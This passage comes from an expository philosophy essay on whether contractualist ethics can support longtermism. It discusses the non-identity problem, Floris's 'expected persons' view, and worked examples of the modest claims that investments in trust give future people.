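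In the 2019 version of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill also pointed out that people can be obliged to vote, or to fight in a just war, even though doing so barely improves any other individual's prospects. Heikkinen answers that weak claims can still create duties when there are no stronger competing claims. You may have a duty to vote, for example, but not if you would have to leave someone to die on your way to the polling station.

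### People who would not otherwise have existed

Curran assumes that future people have the same kind of claims as people alive today, and that our choices don't affect how many people there will be. Both assumptions favor longtermists, and the first is controversial because of Derek Parfit's non-identity problem.

Suppose a government chooses a reckless AI policy over a cautious one. The choice will affect where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so within a few centuries everyone alive will be someone who would not have existed under the cautious policy. Suppose one of them, a woman born in 2300, has a hard life that is still worth living. She can't complain that the cautious policy would have been better for her, because under that policy she would never have been born.

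According to Heikkinen, Mogensen uses this problem to argue against the claim that we ought to put the far future first. Longtermists can't easily avoid it by focusing on quality of life. Southan (2022) notes in *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'* that Greaves and MacAskill can make their case without assuming that it is good to add happy people, since we might improve life for a large population that will exist anyway. But the people with the better lives would usually be different from those who would otherwise have had the worse ones.

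Rahul Kumar replies that we can owe something to whoever occupies a certain position, regardless of who that turns out to be. A builder who gives a school a roof that will collapse in sixty years wrongs the pupils sitting under it when it falls, even if they would never have been born had their grandparents not met at the school.

Kumar's reply works less well for extinction, because no future people would exist. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argued in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017) that, for a contractualist, extinction can be wrong because of the pain, early death or distress it causes to people who exist. In her view, preventing others from being born doesn't count, because someone who never exists can't reasonably reject anything.

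If she is right, a contractualist cannot count the hundred trillion future lives as a reason to prevent extinction, and can count only the claims of people alive today, each as weak as before. Future people would have a much clearer complaint about a catastrophe that left humanity alive in terrible conditions, especially if their lives were so bad that they would have been better off not existing.

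### Weaker rights for distant people

In *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, Floris (2026) defends a position between giving future people full claims against us and giving them none. He argues that people in the distant future already have rights against us as "expected persons", meaning persons who are likely enough to exist. On his view, we can violate these rights now even if nobody is ever harmed. If we ignore climate change for trivial benefits, we wrong the people of two thousand years from now, even if a generation in between repairs the damage.

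However, Floris thinks these rights are weaker than those of people alive today, since being an expected person matters only because being an actual person does. He compares this to having an opportunity to educate a poor community, which is valuable only because educating it is valuable. When distant future people are born, they will have the same moral status that we have now.

Weaker rights can still take priority if more is at stake. Preventing severe climate damage matters more than trivial benefits for people today. But if the same money could feed people who are hungry now, and the interests on both sides are equally weighty, Floris would feed the hungry. He concludes that the far future can be a key moral priority, but not the most important one.

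The comparison with education is less convincing when a future person is certain to exist. An opportunity may be worth less than what it could lead to, partly because it might not lead there. If a hospital could store a dose of medicine for a patient who was certain to need it in 2200, there would be no such doubt, yet on this view a patient with the same illness today would still have the stronger right. If a future person's claim is already discounted because she may never exist, also giving her a lower status may count the same uncertainty twice.

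Extinction also poses a problem for Floris's view that expected persons have rights because they will probably exist. An act that was certain to end humanity would make their existence impossible. Floris would need to measure the probability of their existence before the decision, or else the most destructive acts would wrong no future people.

### What a contractualist can still do for the future

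Curran thinks that an ex ante contractualist who wants to help people in the far future should look for projects that are very likely to benefit them. She suggests leaving money in trust, or speeding up progress by funding research, health care and literacy.

But these benefits may be too small to compete. If progress arrives five years early, everyone afterwards is somewhat better off, perhaps about 5 per cent richer if incomes grow at 1 per cent a year. The total benefit could be huge, but nobody would have a claim nearly as strong as that of a patient dying today.

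Money in trust has a similar problem. Suppose Arthur invests his $1 million donation for 200 years at 3 per cent above inflation, and it grows to about $369 million. If the trustees divide it among 100 million citizens, each gets $3.69. If they spend it on operations at today's price of $100,000 each, they can save about 3,700 lives. But Arthur can't know who will need an operation, so each future citizen gains only a 37-in-a-million chance of being saved, which makes her claim about 27,000 times weaker than that of a patient today.

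The trust does better when claims are judged ex post, because the 3,700 people who would die without it have strong claims whoever they turn out to be. Curran notes that judging ex post leaves more room for helping the future, but only if the project greatly changes the probability of a benefit or harm. The trust might not meet this condition. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that war, theft or a change in the law wipes it out, it has only a 13 per cent chance of lasting 200 years. It would still save about 500 people in expectation, but all 3,700 would depend on the same fund, so each of their claims would be at 13 per cent of full strength. A strict non-aggregationist would have to treat the ten patients now. A partial aggregationist could choose the trust if she counted claims as weak as a tenth of a patient's.
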